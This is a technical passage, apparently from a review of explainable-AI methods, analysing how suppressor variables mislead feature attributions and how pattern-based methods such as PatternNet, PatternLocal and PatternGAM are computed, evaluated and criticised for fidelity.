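The variance of the noise falls from 0.8 to s1²(1 − c²) = 0.6. What remains of the noise is independent of X2, so X2 cannot reduce it any further, and this is the best linear combination. Wilming and colleagues reach the same result from the general formula for an optimal classifier of this kind, which multiplies the inverse of the noise covariance matrix by the difference between the class means. They then scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1:

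w1 = 1/√(1 + k²) ≈ 0.85 and w2 = −k/√(1 + k²) ≈ −0.53.

The model predicts class 1 when its output is positive and class −1 when it is negative. It is right in about 90% of cases. A classifier using only X1 is right in about 87%, and one using only X2 is right in 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The pattern gives X2 a score of exactly zero. Its covariance with the output is

Cov(X2, output) = w1·Cov(X1, X2) + w2·Var(X2) ≈ 0.845 × 0.316 − 0.535 × 0.5 = 0.

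The two terms cancel for any correlation and any variances, because w2 = −k·w1 and k·Var(X2) = Cov(X1, X2). The covariance of X1 with the output is about 1.35, and dividing by the output's variance, about 1.14, gives a pattern of (1.18, 0).

As in the earlier examples, the suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. With variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, its weight is just over twice as large, so looking only at the highest scores would not solve the problem. Choosing a simpler model would not help either, because this one is already linear with two inputs, and its weights are the best possible.

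### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the attributions that a range of methods produce for this model. The table shows what several of these methods give, by their definitions, when both inputs are 1 and the output is therefore about 0.31.

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline of 0 | 0.85 | −0.53 |
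| Marginal Shapley value | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Counterfactual (smallest change that brings the output to 0) | −0.26 | 0.17 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling the input) | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| Partial dependence (average output after setting the input to 1) | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| M-plot (average output among cases where the input is 1) | 0.81 | 0 |
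| Pattern | 1.18 | 0 |

The first three rows agree because each input lies exactly 1 above both its baseline and its mean. LIME can be grouped with them because it fits a linear model to one that is already linear, so it approximately recovers the original weights, up to a common factor.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. Here it moves the readings from (1, 1) to about (0.74, 1.17), which means raising X2. That change would bring the inputs to the model's decision boundary, but raising X2 in the world would not change Z.

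For Shapley values, the result depends on the variant. The conditional variant uses the correlation between the inputs but still gives X2 a nonzero value. Adding X2 first leaves the expected output unchanged, because X2 alone is uninformative. Adding it after X1 shows how much of X1 is probably noise and lowers the expected output by about 0.50. X2's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.25.

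Another variant divides R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains, among the inputs. If an analyst trains a new model for every subset of inputs, X2 gets credit, because a model with both inputs explains more of the variance than a model with X1 alone. If the analyst uses only the one trained model and counts each input's contribution as its weight times its correlation with the target, X2 gets zero, because it is uncorrelated with the target.

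A partial dependence plot shows the average output when an input is set to a given value, while an M-plot shows the average output among cases where the input already has that value. Setting X2 to 1 while X1 varies as usual lowers the average output by 0.53. Among cases where X2 is 1, X1 also tends to be higher, and the two effects cancel, so the M-plot for X2 is flat. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) scores an input by how much its M-plot varies, so it also gives X2 a zero. Wilming and colleagues caution that M-plots can mislead when the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

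Two of the paper's formulas contain errors. The pattern formula omits the variance of the signal from the score for X1, and the integrated gradients formula has squared values where the method's definition gives unsquared differences. Neither error changes the conclusion that the pattern gives X2 a score of zero and integrated gradients generally do not.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

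The methods that give X2 a zero all use information about the data as well as the model. A second data set shows why the model alone is not enough. Suppose the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated, with the same variances as before, and X2 now contains some signal, so that X2 = −0.40·Z + H2. The optimal weights are again about 0.85 and −0.53, but this time X2 gets its weight because it is informative. A classifier that used X2 alone would be right in about 71% of cases.

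A method that examines only the model must give X2 the same score in both situations. It violates the SAP in the first if that score is nonzero, and misses an informative input that the model uses in the second if the score is zero. More generally, Haufe and colleagues (2026) point out that weights that cancel noise in one data set would combine separate pieces of information in another. They see the main technical cause of the problem as the assumption, made openly or tacitly by many methods, that inputs are independent.

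However, the conditional Shapley value shows that using the data is not sufficient. Another approach is to change the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing the correlations between inputs also removes the suppressor's credit.

### Deletion tests reward the same behaviour

Pixel flipping is a common deletion test for images. Wilming and colleagues (2023) represent it by setting an input's weight to zero and calculating the rise in the mean squared error. For X2, the rise is

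w1²·c²·s1² ≈ 0.71 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14.

Removing X2 raises the error from 0.45 to 0.60, and removing X1 raises it to 1.14. Shuffling the values of X2 raises the error twice as much as removing it, by 0.29 instead of 0.14, because shuffling ends the cancellation and also adds unrelated noise to the output.

This test counts X2 as important, so a method that gives it a nonzero score looks faithful, and the pattern, which gives it zero, appears to miss an important input. Wilming and colleagues note that a deletion test produces a number for each input and so can count as an attribution method itself. On that view, it is unsurprising that the test and the methods it favors both give X2 a nonzero score.

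With these noise variances, the test still ranks X1 above X2 at every correlation. It also correctly shows that the model performs worse without X2, since accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The proof establishes that a deletion test cannot neutrally compare methods that aim to report functional dependence with methods that aim to report association with the target.

### How far the proofs reach

One counterexample refutes the claim that a nonzero score guarantees an association with the target, but it does not show how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Wilming and colleagues say in *Scrutinizing XAI* that this is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields, and they recommend simulations with realistic data for each application. The 2023 formulas cover a linear model with two inputs, but *Feature salience* cites later work that extends the finding to nonlinear settings.

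Real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly independent of the target. Suppose that X2 in the original model contains a trace of signal, so that X2 = 0.05·Z + H2. It then belongs to F_dep, and a method can give it any score without violating the SAP. The best model still subtracts 0.57·X2 from X1, almost as much as before, even though a high X2 is now weak evidence for class 1. The weight still mostly cancels noise, and its sign is opposite to that of X2's association with the target. Wilming and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that it is unclear what score such an input should get.

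### The reply from the model's side

Someone who wants attributions to report functional dependence can accept every number in the table, because adding 1 to the X2 cell does lower the output by 0.53. On this view, the proofs show that the scores correctly describe how the output depends on the inputs, not which inputs carry information about the target.

Proponents of the SAP accept part of this. Haufe and colleagues (2026) write that most existing methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, and acknowledge that "correct explanation" can be defined in several ways. Wilming and colleagues agree that knowing which inputs influence the output may help developers debug a model.

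They answer that this knowledge is not enough. They object that editing one of several correlated inputs reveals little about real cases. They also point out that researchers promote attribution methods for purposes that require information about the target, as in the flu example.

Haufe and colleagues add that scores should count as an explanation only if they have a well-defined formal meaning. They criticize the LIME paper for never defining which features should be highlighted, so that importance is just whatever the algorithm outputs. This criticism is stronger against LIME than against the gradient or the marginal Shapley value, which both have an exact meaning in terms of the model's function.

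The definition of the SAP is compatible with both positions, because it applies only to scores that "indicate importance". If a hospital's software labels the score for age as the effect of editing the age field on the predicted risk, then −0.53 is correct and isn't a statement about the disease. If the software lists age among the "most important factors" for a patient, doctors have reason to read the list as medical information, and the score should then satisfy the SAP. The proofs cannot show whether a more careful label would stop doctors from reading the score as a fact about the disease, which would have to be tested in a study of doctors.

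## How pattern-based attributions are computed from a trained model

The pattern formula applies to a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Most models in use are more complicated, so computing a pattern-based attribution first requires finding a linear part or linear approximation of the model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues introduced together, apply the formula to each neuron of a network. PatternLocal applies it to a linear approximation of the model near one prediction. PatternGAM adapts it to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input.

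Each method takes the weights or curves from the model and estimates the covariances from data. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and PatternLocal need only the inputs, not the target values. They estimate what varies with the model's computations, so their scores are informative about the target only if those computations are informative about it.

### Splitting a neuron's input

A neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results to get o = wᵀx. Kindermans and colleagues assume that x consists of a signal s, which produces o, and a distractor, which the weights cancel. They define the signal by the neuron's own output o, which may have little to do with the target if the neuron is deep inside a network.

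The split has to satisfy two conditions:

wᵀs = o and wᵀ(x − s) = 0.

The weights alone cannot settle it. If the four-sensor model is treated as a single neuron with weights (1, −1, 0, 0), the signal (1, 0, 1, 0)·o meets both conditions, but so does (2, 1, 0, 0)·o, because 2 − 1 = 1. Almost any direction works after rescaling. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a requirement that involves the data: once the estimated signal ŝ has been subtracted, the residual x − ŝ should reveal nothing about o. Their quality measure is

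ρ = 1 − max over v of corr(o, vᵀ(x − ŝ)).

To calculate ρ, one fits a linear regression that predicts o from the residual. The value is 1 if the best prediction has a correlation of 0 with o, and 0 if the residual contains everything needed to reconstruct o.

The simplest way to get a perfect score is to assume that the signal is a fixed direction multiplied by the neuron's output, ŝ = a·o. The residual is uncorrelated with o exactly when a = Cov(x, o) / Var(o), which is the pattern from brain imaging with the neuron's output in place of the model's. Kindermans and colleagues call this the linear estimator.

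Older methods also contain an estimate of the signal, usually an implicit one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network as a set of contributions, treats the whole input as signal. DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, which pass a modified gradient back to the image, assume that the signal lies along the weights. The table applies each assumption to the four-sensor model with readings (3, 2, 1, 0.5) and output 1.

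| Assumed signal | Estimated signal | Weight times signal | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | (3, 2, 1, 0.5) | (3, −2, 0, 0) | no residual |
| Along the weights | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Along the pattern | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The third column is the attribution, which is how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. Its entries add up to 1 in every row because wᵀŝ = o, so a correct total does not show that the split is right. With the pattern, x1 gets all the attribution because the heartbeat sensor x2 has a weight but no signal, and x3 has a signal but no weight. Multiplying weight by pattern therefore keeps only inputs that the model uses and that vary with its output.

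The first row shows a weakness in the quality measure. An estimator that treats the whole input as signal leaves no residual, so it always passes the test, even though it gives the heartbeat sensor a score of −2. The measure is useful only for comparing estimators that treat just part of the input as signal.

### Rectified neurons

In many networks, each neuron is followed by a rectifier, or ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The weights then have to cancel the distractor only when o is positive, because the rectifier discards everything else. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a single pattern for all inputs is too crude, and they estimate one pattern for cases where o is positive and another for the rest:

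ŝ = a₊·o if o > 0, and ŝ = a₋·o otherwise.

The pattern for positive cases is

a₊ = (E₊[x·o] − E₊[x]·E[o]) / (wᵀE₊[x·o] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[o]),

where E₊ is the average over cases with a positive o and E is the average over all cases. The numerator is the contribution of the positive cases to the covariance between x and o. The denominator rescales the result so that wᵀa₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is the same with averages over the remaining cases. If the relation between x and o is linear throughout, both patterns reduce to the linear one.

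A small network shows what the separation achieves. Suppose that it computes x1 − x2 with two rectified neurons,

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1),

and then subtracts h2 from h1. The readings (3, 2, 1, 0.5) give h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and an output of 1. Only h1 is active, so it should get all the credit.

The linear estimator fails here. If the brain signal y is distributed symmetrically around 0, h1 has a covariance of ½ with the output and h2 has a covariance of −½, so the output neuron's pattern is (½, −½). Multiplying this pattern by the neuron's weights, (1, −1), gives half the credit to h2. Since h2 is inactive, the rectifier blocks this half from reaching the inputs. When the output is positive, however, h1 equals the output and h2 is 0, so the two-part estimator gives a pattern of (1, 0) and all the credit goes to h1.

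### The backward pass

PatternNet and PatternAttribution combine the neurons' patterns the way a gradient is calculated, starting from the output and working back one layer at a time. In an ordinary gradient calculation, each active neuron multiplies what it receives from the layer above by its weights and passes the results down to its inputs. Inactive neurons pass nothing down, so only a₊ is needed at this stage.

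- PatternNet replaces the weights w with the pattern a₊. It produces an estimate of the signal in the same form as the input, so for a photograph it produces another picture.
- PatternAttribution replaces w with the products of each weight and the matching entry of a₊. It produces a map of how much each input contributes to the output.

The rule for PatternAttribution comes from deep Taylor decomposition, an extension of LRP. That method chooses a reference point x₀ at which the neuron's output would be 0, then divides the credit R that the neuron has received according to

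w ⊙ (x − x₀) / (wᵀx) · R,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Kindermans and colleagues take the estimated distractor as the reference point. The difference x − x₀ is then the estimated signal a₊·wᵀx, the factor wᵀx cancels, and w ⊙ a₊ · R remains.

In the rectified network above, h1 has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0). PatternNet therefore gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and PatternAttribution gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Both assign zero to the heartbeat sensor, as they would for the single neuron.

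### Why the guarantee is lost in deeper networks

For one linear neuron, the pattern gives an input a score of zero exactly when that input is uncorrelated with the neuron's output. A suppressor is uncorrelated with the output if the neuron is the best linear predictor of the target, but it may not be if the neuron is poorly fitted. With weights of (1, −0.8, 0, 0), for example, the output is y + 0.2d, which still contains some of the heartbeat, so the pattern gives x2 a score of 0.19.

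Hidden neurons in a well-trained network can break it too, because only the network's final output has to predict the target. A network without rectifiers can also compute x1 − x2 using two hidden neurons. One adds x1 and x2 to get y + 2d, and the other passes on x2, which is d. The output neuron subtracts twice the second from the first to recover y.

All of the output neuron's credit goes to the neuron that computes x1 + x2, since d alone is uncorrelated with y. But that neuron's output contains a large heartbeat component. The neuron's pattern is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0), so PatternNet gives x2 a score of 0.4 when the output is 1. PatternAttribution gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), which also gives x2 credit.

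The network makes perfect predictions and computes the same function as the single neuron, whose pattern assigns zero to x2. The guarantee therefore does not extend from single neurons to networks, even when every neuron is linear. Kindermans and colleagues claim theoretical soundness only for linear models and rely on experiments for deep networks.

### Experiments on VGG-16

If the noise reaching a neuron had equal variance in every input and no correlations between inputs, no choice of weights could cancel it. Training would then favor the smallest weights that extract the signal. These point in the same direction as the signal, so patterns would add nothing. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues tested whether this is true of a real network, using VGG-16, an image classifier with five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small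 set of weights across the whole image, while each neuron in a dense layer receives all the outputs of the layer below.

They estimated the patterns on half of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted the regressions for ρ on the other half and measured the results on 50,000 validation images. The weight direction removed some of the information from the residual in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in the higher layers. Both pattern estimators did much better in every layer. The two estimators performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part estimator was best in the dense layers.

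This is good evidence that the weights of VGG-16 mostly do not point along the signals its neurons detect. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are good explanations, because they were designed to score well on this measure. Kindermans and colleagues also report that the linear estimator's residual in the dense layers remained considerably correlated with the output. This is puzzling because the formula sets that correlation to zero on the data used for fitting. The rectifier may be the cause. In the small rectified network, the linear estimator's residual is |y|/2 in both hidden neurons. For a normally distributed y, this is uncorrelated with y but has a correlation of 0.52 with max(0, y).

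The other experiment was a deletion test of the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total attribution, and replaced up to 100 of them with the average color. This covers about 16% of the image. They then measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its original prediction. From slowest to fastest, the rankings were:

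1. random order
2. the linear pattern estimator
3. the weight direction
4. the whole input as signal
5. the two-part pattern estimator, by a large margin

The linear pattern did worse than the weights it was meant to improve on, even though it scored high in the layer-by-layer comparison. A good estimate for each neuron evidently does not ensure a good attribution for the network. Misdirected credit, as in the rectified example, may be part of the reason, but the experiment did not test this.

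The two-part estimator did well on the deletion test, so it found patches that mattered to the network's prediction. Deletion tests cannot show whether such patches carry information about the target, and the images had no labels marking which pixels were informative. Kindermans and colleagues also compared heat maps by eye and found PatternAttribution's the crispest, though crispness does not establish that a map is correct.

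Most of the computation happens before the first explanation. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors, compared with several days for training the network. Measuring ρ took about another 24 hours per estimator. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation, so the method is fast enough for real-time use. The method requires access to the network's weights and a large sample of its input data.

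### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, a method that explains one prediction at a time without using the model's layers. It works in two steps.

The method first fits a linear model to the original model's behavior near the input being explained, x*. LIME, Kernel SHAP or the gradient can supply this local surrogate. The result is a weight vector w and a surrogate output ỹ = wᵀh(x), where h is an optional simplification of the input. For images, h may group pixels into patches called superpixels.

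The second step uses real data from the neighborhood of x* and reverses the direction of the regression. Instead of predicting the output from the inputs, it predicts the inputs from the surrogate output. It looks for the vector u that minimizes

E_Π ‖h(x) − u·ỹ‖² + λ‖u‖².

E_Π is an average that gives more weight to data close to x*, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives (E_Π[ỹ²] + λ)·u = E_Π[h(x)·ỹ]. For variables with mean zero in the neighborhood, the solution is

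a = Cov_Π(h(x), ỹ) / (Var_Π(ỹ) + λ).

With λ = 0, this is the linear pattern of the surrogate, computed from nearby data. The penalty divides every score by the same amount, so adjusting λ cannot change the ranking of the inputs. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested a penalty on the absolute size of the scores, which can set small scores to exactly zero.

They illustrate the method with three inputs:

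x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d.

The target is the sign of s1·s2, and the model recovers this product by computing (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The input x3 only removes d. For independent quantities with mean zero, the product s1·s2 is uncorrelated with all three inputs, so the ordinary pattern formula does not work and a local approximation is needed.

The gradient of the product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). At a point where s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, it is (1, 2, 1), so x3 gets as high a score as x1. If s1, s2 and d have variance 1 and are independent in the neighborhood, multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix gives

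- x1: 2·1 − 1·2 + 1·1 = 1
- x2: −1·1 + 2·2 − 1·1 = 2
- x3: 1·1 − 1·2 + 1·1 = 0

PatternLocal therefore gives x3 a zero. Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs at every point, whatever the variance of d.

The proof assumes that s1, s2 and d remain independent within the neighborhood. This is a strong assumption, because choosing cases with similar values of x1 conditions on a collider. Among cases where s1 + d is close to a given value, a high s1 goes with a low d. The effect can be calculated for normally distributed data and a bell-shaped neighborhood. The table shows the scores relative to that of x1, with the gradient (1, 2, 1) as the surrogate.

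| Width of the neighborhood (standard deviation) | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.96 |

In a very small neighborhood, the inputs vary almost independently and by equal amounts, so the pattern reduces to the gradient and x3 regains its score. A wide neighborhood removes the suppressor from the attribution, but the surrogate then no longer approximates the model over much of the data.

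PatternLocal's scores in this example also go beyond the statistical association property (SAP) as defined in the previous section. If s1 and s2 are symmetric around zero, neither x1 nor x2 alone carries information about the sign of s1·s2, so neither has a marginal association with the target. PatternLocal still gives both a nonzero score. This is sensible for this model, but it means the method removes some inputs without a marginal association and keeps others.

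### How PatternLocal performed

Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, five methods that use gradients or similar backward passes, and two edge detectors that use the image but not the model. They used artificial images in which the informative pixels were known, and explained only classifiers with an accuracy above 90%.

The main data set was XAI-TRIS, with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each version of the task. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noise. In the linear task, the class depends on which shape is present. In the XOR task, both shapes appear and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. In the third task, the shapes are shifted and rotated at random. Each task comes with either uncorrelated noise, which produces no suppressors, or smoothed noise, which turns background pixels into suppressors because they can be used to cancel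 the noise on the shapes.

The study used two error measures. Earth mover's distance is how far the attribution scores must be moved to match the informative pixels, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance between two pixels. Importance mass error is the share of the total score that lies outside the informative pixels.

PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the XOR and shifted-shape tasks. But the edge detectors matched or beat it on shifted shapes with smoothed noise, because sharp shapes on a smooth background are easy to find without any model. In another experiment on the XOR task, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced uncorrelated noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is the best evidence that it handles suppressors as intended. They also found that its maps were visibly better on images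 with uncorrelated noise, where there are no suppressors to remove, so some of its advantage must have another source.

The results were more mixed on 7,500 brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels with artificial lesions, where the classifier had to distinguish regular from irregular lesion shapes. The table shows average errors for some of the methods, first using all scores and then only those above 0.9.

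| Method | Distance, all scores | Mass error, all scores | Distance, top scores | Mass error, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

When all scores counted, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the many small scores that superpixels spread over the image, and they consider comparing only the top scores more realistic. When only the top scores counted, PatternLocal had the lowest distance of all the methods, but integrated gradients still put a larger share of its top scores on the lesions, though its results varied greatly from scan to scan (standard deviation 0.428). These figures show a consistent improvement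 over LIME, the method PatternLocal corrects, but do not support the general conclusion that PatternLocal outperforms existing methods on both data sets.

The tuning also favored PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings by minimizing the earth mover's distance to the known informative pixels on validation images. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, LIME had one, and several competitors had none. A hospital would not know which pixels are informative, so it could not choose the width of the neighborhood this way. The benchmark results therefore show how well PatternLocal can do with good settings, and a user who has to guess them may get worse results. The researchers also applied the method to EEG recordings of people imagining movements and judged the explanations physiologically plausible, but the correct explanations for such data are unknown.

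Each tuning run took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. PatternLocal also needs representative data close to every input it explains, which may be unavailable for rare cases or private records. For images, a given position has to mean roughly the same thing across images. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet this requirement, but ordinary photographs often do not. The covariances are hard to estimate when there are few images and many pixels. The scans had 16,384 pixels but only 2,500 training images, and grouping the pixels into superpixels made the problem manageable but blurred the lesion boundaries.

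### PatternGAM

Generalized additive models (GAMs) have a reputation for being interpretable without any attribution method. A GAM predicts some transformation g of the expected target by adding up curves:

g(E[y | x]) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

For a yes-or-no target, g is usually the log odds. The curves, called shape functions, can take any form, and some models also add functions of two inputs. A suppressor can have a rising or falling curve for the same reason that it can have a nonzero weight in a linear model. A rising curve therefore does not necessarily mean that the target becomes more likely as the input increases, although users commonly read it that way.

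Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the pattern to such models with PatternGAM. They take the curves from the model and calculate from data how each one varies with the transformed output:

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ)).

A feature's score is zero when its curve's values are uncorrelated with the transformed output. If every curve is a straight line, fᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢ·xᵢ, the formula gives the weight times the linear pattern. This is also PatternAttribution's rule for a single linear neuron, so the scores for the four-sensor model are again (1, 0, 0, 0).

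Because the curves can have arbitrary scales, Clark and colleagues also correct them. For each curve, they fit a logistic regression with that curve as the only input, then use the fitted slope bᵢ and offset dᵢ to form the corrected curve bᵢ·fᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ. They report that the corrected curves satisfy the SAP, unlike the originals. A slope of zero flattens a suppressor's curve, and a negative slope turns a curve upside down.

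Clark and colleagues applied the method to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to interpret a model that predicts death. One input was uninformative about mortality but had a curve because the model used it as a suppressor. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction to its association with mortality, so a doctor who read the original curve would have got that association backwards. A third input was predictive on its own but contributed little once the model had the others. They also report significant improvements over popular attribution methods on XAI-TRIS, using a version of the earth mover's distance that does not penalize a method for leaving out informative pixels.

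PatternGAM needs no neighborhood and no backward pass, but any ambiguity in the curves carries over to its attributions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several forms of non-identifiability, in which the data do not determine a unique set of curves. In an extreme case, the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, a model can put its whole curve on either input and make the same predictions on all real data. The covariance formula then gives a score of 1 to the input with the curve and 0 to the other. The corrected curves have the same limitation, because no choice of slope can give shape to a completely flat curve.

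## Whether pattern-based attributions still describe the model

The linear pattern handles duplicated inputs differently from PatternGAM. If inputs a and b are always equal, the pattern gives both a score of 1, whichever of them the model reads. The scores therefore don't show what would happen if the sensor for b failed. This example illustrates a general criticism of patterns, that they lose model fidelity, or faithfulness. Three short derivations show how far this criticism is true.

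### Three derivations

The pattern's entry for input j is Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ). This formula depends on the model only through its outputs ŷ on the data, so two models with the same outputs have the same pattern. Suppose the laboratory adds a fifth sensor, x5, whose reading always equals that of x1. The models x1 − x2 and x5 − x2 then agree on every recording, and both have the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Their filters are (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 1), so only the second model fails if x5 breaks.

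The second derivation concerns ordinary least squares. As with the imperfect heartbeat sensor earlier, it leaves an error r = y − ŷ that is uncorrelated with every input. Since y = ŷ + r,

Cov(xⱼ, y) = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) + Cov(xⱼ, r) = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ).

On the training data, the pattern is therefore each input's covariance with the target, divided by a constant, Var(ŷ). Apart from scale, an analyst can compute it without fitting a model.

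In the four-sensor example, the best model becomes (x1 + x3)/3 when the laboratory removes x2. The covariances of x1 and x3 with the output both stay at 1, and their pattern entries both rise from 1 to 1.5. The ratio of the entries therefore stays the same and does not show that the model has started to use x3.

Some classifiers behave the same way. Logistic regression without a penalty leaves errors uncorrelated with the inputs, if we treat the predicted probability as the output. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of linear discriminant analysis, where the pattern formula cancels the inverse covariance matrix in the weights and returns a multiple of the difference between the class means. That difference can be computed from the data alone by averaging the inputs in each class.

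The third derivation splits the covariance into the part that comes from an input's own weight and the part that comes from the weights of the others:

Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) = wⱼ·Var(xⱼ) + Σ wₖ·Cov(xⱼ, xₖ), summing over all k other than j.

For x3, the first part is 0 because its weight is 0, and the second part is 1, which comes entirely from the weight on x1. For x2, the first part is −1 and the second is 1, so they cancel. As x3 shows, an input can get a score even if its weight is 0. The formula would even give a score to a sensor that the laboratory recorded but never connected to the model.

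The charge is therefore correct if someone reads a pattern as a list of the inputs that the output depends on.

### When the pattern follows the model

The second derivation fails as soon as the model's errors correlate with the inputs. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, is a common example. Its solution satisfies

Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) = Cov(xⱼ, y) − λ·wⱼ.

With only x1 and x2 as inputs and λ = 0.5, the weights are about 0.55 and −0.36, and the output is about 0.55y + 0.18d. The pattern is (2.2, 0.55). The heartbeat sensor, x2, now scores a quarter as high as x1, although its covariance with the target is still zero. This score correctly reflects the model, because the penalty has made the weight on x2 too small to cancel the whole heartbeat. An analysis of only the inputs and the target could not have shown this.

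In general, the difference between the two covariances, Cov(xⱼ, y) − Cov(xⱼ, ŷ), is the covariance between the input and the model's error. Comparing them therefore shows which inputs vary with the error. This check works best on new data, because a least-squares model that has fitted chance correlations still passes it on its own training data.

The second derivation can also apply to nonlinear models. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the target among cases with the same inputs. The errors of that prediction are uncorrelated with every input, however complicated the relation between inputs and target is. A neural network that predicts a quantity as well as its inputs allow therefore has the same global pattern as the data, apart from scale. The better the model predicts, the less this pattern adds to a plain correlation analysis. Patterns for single neurons, or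 for a small region of the data, can still depend on the model, because a hidden neuron or a local approximation does not have to predict the target.

A reader who has both the pattern and the covariance matrix of the inputs can recover the whole linear model, unless some input is an exact linear combination of the others, like the duplicate x5. A doctor who sees only a bar chart of scores cannot. For a linear model, a = Σx w / Var(ŷ), so solving Σx u = a gives the filter divided by the variance of the output, and 1/(uᵀa) recovers that variance. In the four-sensor example, a = (1, 0, 1, 0) gives u = (1, −1, 0, 0), which is the filter itself because uᵀa = 1.

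Showing the filter next to the pattern is more practical, and it can settle some cases that showing only one of them cannot. Suppose a hiring model computes the test score minus 0.5·g, where g is 1 for one group and −1 for another of equal size. Suppose also that skill has variance 1 and does not differ between the groups.

- If the test distorts the result, so that the score is skill + 0.5·g, the model's output is skill. The pattern gives g a score of 0.
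- If the test measures skill correctly, the output is skill − 0.5·g. The pattern gives g a score of −0.4.

The weight is −0.5 in both cases. The pattern shows whether the outputs favor a group, but in the first case it does not show that the model uses g.

### PatternLocal's claim to fidelity

Gjølbye and colleagues claim that PatternLocal remains faithful to the model because it starts from a surrogate of it. They write that using the true label instead of the surrogate's output "would explain the task".

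With this choice, if the model has learned a wrong rule, a good surrogate reproduces that rule and the scores reflect it. But even when the surrogate is accurate, the scores may not show how each input affects the model's output. In the paper's three-input example, the product is (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), again at the point where its factors are 2 and 1. Raising x3 by 0.1 changes the product from 2 to 2.09, close to the surrogate's prediction of 2.1. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0), so a reader who took them as effects would expect raising x3 to change nothing.

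Weighting the data by distance from the input, which Gjølbye and colleagues also offer as a reason for local fidelity, determines which cases enter the covariance but does not stop an unused input from getting credit if it varies with the surrogate's output in those cases. Tuning against the known informative pixels also did nothing to keep the neighborhood narrow enough for the surrogate to be accurate. The main results do not test the claim of local fidelity, because they measure the match with those same pixels.

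PatternLocal describes the model in a weaker sense. It shows which input features vary with the output of a local surrogate across nearby data, but not which edits to the input would change that output. The surrogate's weights show the latter.

### Attributions that do not depend on the later layers

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also face a criticism unrelated to duplicated or unused inputs. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) examined methods that pass a score back through a network using a modified rule instead of the ordinary gradient, including both pattern methods, Guided BackProp, deep Taylor decomposition and several versions of LRP. It found that most of the maps they produce hardly depend on the later layers, even though those layers decide which class the network predicts.

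One test, based on a 2018 proposal by Adebayo and colleagues, replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the map changes. In an example with PatternAttribution, randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 only reversed the map's sign. Another test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. On an image similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two maps scored very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

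The cause lies in how the layers combine. On the way back, each layer multiplies the incoming vector of scores by a matrix, so the whole pass is a multiplication by one product matrix C. If C has rank 1, it has the form cγᵀ, and for any vector v that arrives from the later layers,

Cv = c·(γᵀv).

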